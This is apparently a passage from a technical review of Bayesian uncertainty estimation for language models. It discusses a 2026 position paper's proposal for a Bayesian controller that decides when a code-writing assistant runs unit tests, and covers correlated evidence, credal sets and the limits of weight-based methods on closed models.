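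Some of the later evidence supports this case. ScalaBL did best when Samplawski and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which questions to label, and Rosso and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty in image networks persists with large datasets. Continual learning gives less support, because the approximate methods Pituk and colleagues tested lost old information when new data arrived. The flat result on Phi-2 also counts against the idea that an adapter's posterior reliably reflects the amount of fine-tuning data.

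The organisers of a November 2024 seminar on Bayesian methods in modern AI, held at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, were also dissatisfied, judging that Bayesian deep learning had often fallen short of its promise in real applications. The causes they listed included the difficulty of approximating posteriors, a shortage of flexible priors and a lack of suitable benchmarks. Further research could ease all of these problems, so the assessment is compatible with the 2024 position paper.

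In the May 2026 paper, Papamarkou and colleagues are more doubtful about language models, and now say it is unclear whether Bayesian methods are useful or feasible for language-model inference. Eight of them were among the 25 who wrote the 2024 paper. They say that keeping a full posterior over a language model's weights has required impractical amounts of computing resources, and that Bayesian methods haven't yet brought major breakthroughs in training such models. They also cite Kirsch's collapse, the cold posterior effect and the failures of Bayesian consistency as reasons to doubt that a posterior over weights is the right place to represent ignorance.

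Papamarkou and colleagues' most general argument would hold even if these technical problems were solved. A language model's probabilities are for the next token, while a user usually needs to decide something else, such as whether to run a test or call an expert. Those probabilities can be spread across several wordings of the same answer, and they can also be high for every token of a program that doesn't work. They therefore propose leaving the language model as it is and putting the Bayesian beliefs in the software that directs it.

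### A controller that decides when to test code

An assistant that writes a Python function from a description could have four components and a controller. One component writes code, another finds similar examples, a third looks for security problems without running the code, and a fourth runs the unit tests. The controller decides which component to use next and when to hand over the result.

The controller keeps a probability for a single fact Y, which is 1 if the current code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. When component i returns a message z, the controller updates its belief r:

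new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × pᵢ(z | y)^αᵢ.

Here pᵢ(z | y) is the probability of that message if the outcome is y. The exponent αᵢ is a reliability weight, and when α = 1 the formula is Bayes' theorem.

Suppose 60% of first drafts pass, and the security checker raises no warning for 90% of the programs that pass and 50% of those that fail. If it raises no warning for a draft, the odds of passing rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 2.7, a probability of 73%. If the checker has been unreliable and α is 0.5, the probability rises only to 67%.

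The controller then compares the expected cost of delivering the code untested with that of testing it first. Suppose delivering faulty code costs $100, running the tests costs $5, and repairing a fault they find costs $20. At a 27% risk of failure, delivering the code untested has an expected cost of $27. Testing first has an expected cost of $5 + 0.27 × $20 = $10.40, so the controller runs the tests. At a 4% risk, delivery would cost $4 and testing $5.80, so the controller would deliver the code untested.

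The designers can estimate the probabilities from past tasks instead of writing them by hand. They can fit a model that predicts from each message whether the code passed, then check its calibration on held-out tasks. This takes much less data than estimating a posterior over billions of weights, and it works even if the designers can't access the language model's internals.

As written, the rule that Papamarkou and colleagues suggest for the reliability weights penalizes components for frequent use. It lowers a component's weight as its total past loss grows, counting only the tasks on which the controller used that component. A component with an average loss of 0.3 over 100 tasks has a total loss of 30. Another with an average loss of 0.6 over 10 tasks has a total of 6, so it gets a higher weight even though it predicts worse. Using the average loss would correct this. Papamarkou and colleagues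 present their examples as starting points, not finished algorithms, and their paper has no experiment comparing such a controller with an ordinary one.

### Misspecified and correlated evidence

The formula multiplies the evidence from successive messages, which assumes that the messages are independent once Y is known. Repeated calls to the same language model violate this assumption. Suppose a model that reviews code is twice as likely to approve working code as faulty code. Starting from even odds, five independent approvals would give odds of 32 to 1 that the code works, or a probability of 97%. If the model repeats its first judgement, the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied would mislead a controller in this way.

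Papamarkou and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend smaller exponents for correlated sources. With α = 0.2, the five repeated approvals count as one. The same exponent would discard most of the evidence from five independent reviewers, so the designers have to estimate how strongly the sources depend on each other. They could also add a variable to the controller for errors that several messages share.

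The model of each component's messages can also be wrong, or become wrong when the tasks change or a supplier updates its language model. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that critics might say the controller only moves the difficulty from the weights to this model. They propose continually recalibrating the model against recorded outcomes and making the updates more cautious when its predictions get worse. This works best when outcomes are quick and objective, as with unit tests. It may never be clear whether an assistant's policy advice was right.

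They also acknowledge that directing a system through prompts and fixed rules works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities limits this approach. They argue for a Bayesian controller in longer tasks with more tools, where errors are more serious and correlated evidence builds up.

The two kinds of Bayesian method can work together. A controller could use the disagreement among sampled adapters as another input and learn from past outcomes how well it predicts errors. If disagreement doesn't help predict errors beyond what the model's ordinary confidence already provides, the controller will learn to give it little influence.

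### When one posterior is not enough

A controller can be wrong even with independent evidence and exact arithmetic if the true cause is not on its list. In another example from the 2026 paper, a system considers three possible causes of a computer outage: a memory leak, a timing error and a change in an outside service. Suppose the real cause is a failed disk, but five independent pieces of evidence each favour a memory leak by two to one over either alternative. Starting from equal probabilities, the controller assigns 94% to the memory leak. Its probabilities must add up to one over the three listed causes, just as a classifier for cats and dogs must divide its probability between cat and dog when given a picture of a bird.

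Adding an "other cause" to the list helps, but someone still has to decide how probable it is and what evidence it would produce. Choosing a prior to represent complete ignorance raises a similar difficulty. If every value of a coin's probability of heads, θ, is equally likely, θ has a 50% chance of exceeding one half, but if every value of θ² is equally likely, that chance is 75%. Both priors look neutral, and the data so far give no reason to prefer either.

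One alternative is a credal set, a set of probability distributions in place of a single one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss such sets as a way to represent ignorance. A simple version for coin tosses uses a whole family of Beta priors and updates each of them. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between

k/(n + 2) and (k + 2)/(n + 2).

Before any tosses, the interval runs from 0 to 1. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, it runs from 0.50 to 0.67, and after 60 in 100, from 0.59 to 0.61. The width shows how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data, and it doesn't depend on choosing one prior from the family.

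Credal sets also avoid a peculiarity of mutual information. If someone knows only that a coin has either two heads or two tails, the mutual information between the next toss and θ is 1 bit. If every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it is 0.28 bits, because the next toss would be partly random even if θ were known. Mutual information therefore assigns more epistemic uncertainty to someone who has ruled out all but two values of θ than to someone who has ruled out none. Rosso and colleagues acknowledge published criticism of the entropy-based measures but keep them because they are practical and have proved useful in applications such as active learning.

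Probability intervals make decisions harder. If a review is worthwhile above a 5% risk of error and the estimated risk is between 2% and 12%, the rule doesn't settle whether to review the case. A cautious user would review it, but with wide intervals might end up reviewing nearly everything. Engineers also need a way to compute the interval for a neural network. If they use the range of predictions from an ensemble, the interval will be narrow and wrong whenever all the members make the same error.

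Papamarkou and colleagues mention two other proposals, which don't use a set of distributions. One compares a model's internal values with those of a reference model. The other needs only prompts and answers, and measures how a model's answers change when a user adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt.

### Models beyond the reach of Bayesian adapters

Tests of Bayesian adapters have reached models with about 30 billion weights. Lin and colleagues tested them on Qwen3-30B, which uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. The benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues covered models of up to 14 billion weights. GPT-3, on which Hu and colleagues tried ordinary LoRA in 2021, has 175 billion. Ten passes through a model of that size may be too slow or expensive for routine use.

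Many users can't apply most methods for estimating uncertainty over weights, because the company that runs the model doesn't release the weights. BLoB has to backpropagate through the frozen layers, a Laplace approximation needs derivatives of the answer scores, and noise injection has to change values inside the network. A customer who only sends prompts and receives text can't do any of these. If the company offers fine-tuning, the customer could create an ensemble by ordering several adapters trained on the same data in different random orders and comparing their answers, but would pay for each training run and every extra answer.

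Users outside the company that holds a model's weights can work only with the model's outputs. They can sample several answers and compare their meanings, prompt the model for a confidence estimate, or check an answer with a different model. A Bayesian controller can combine these signals if the user has recorded enough past outcomes to learn how reliable each one is. Only the company can test whether sampling the weights of its largest models would catch errors that these signals miss.
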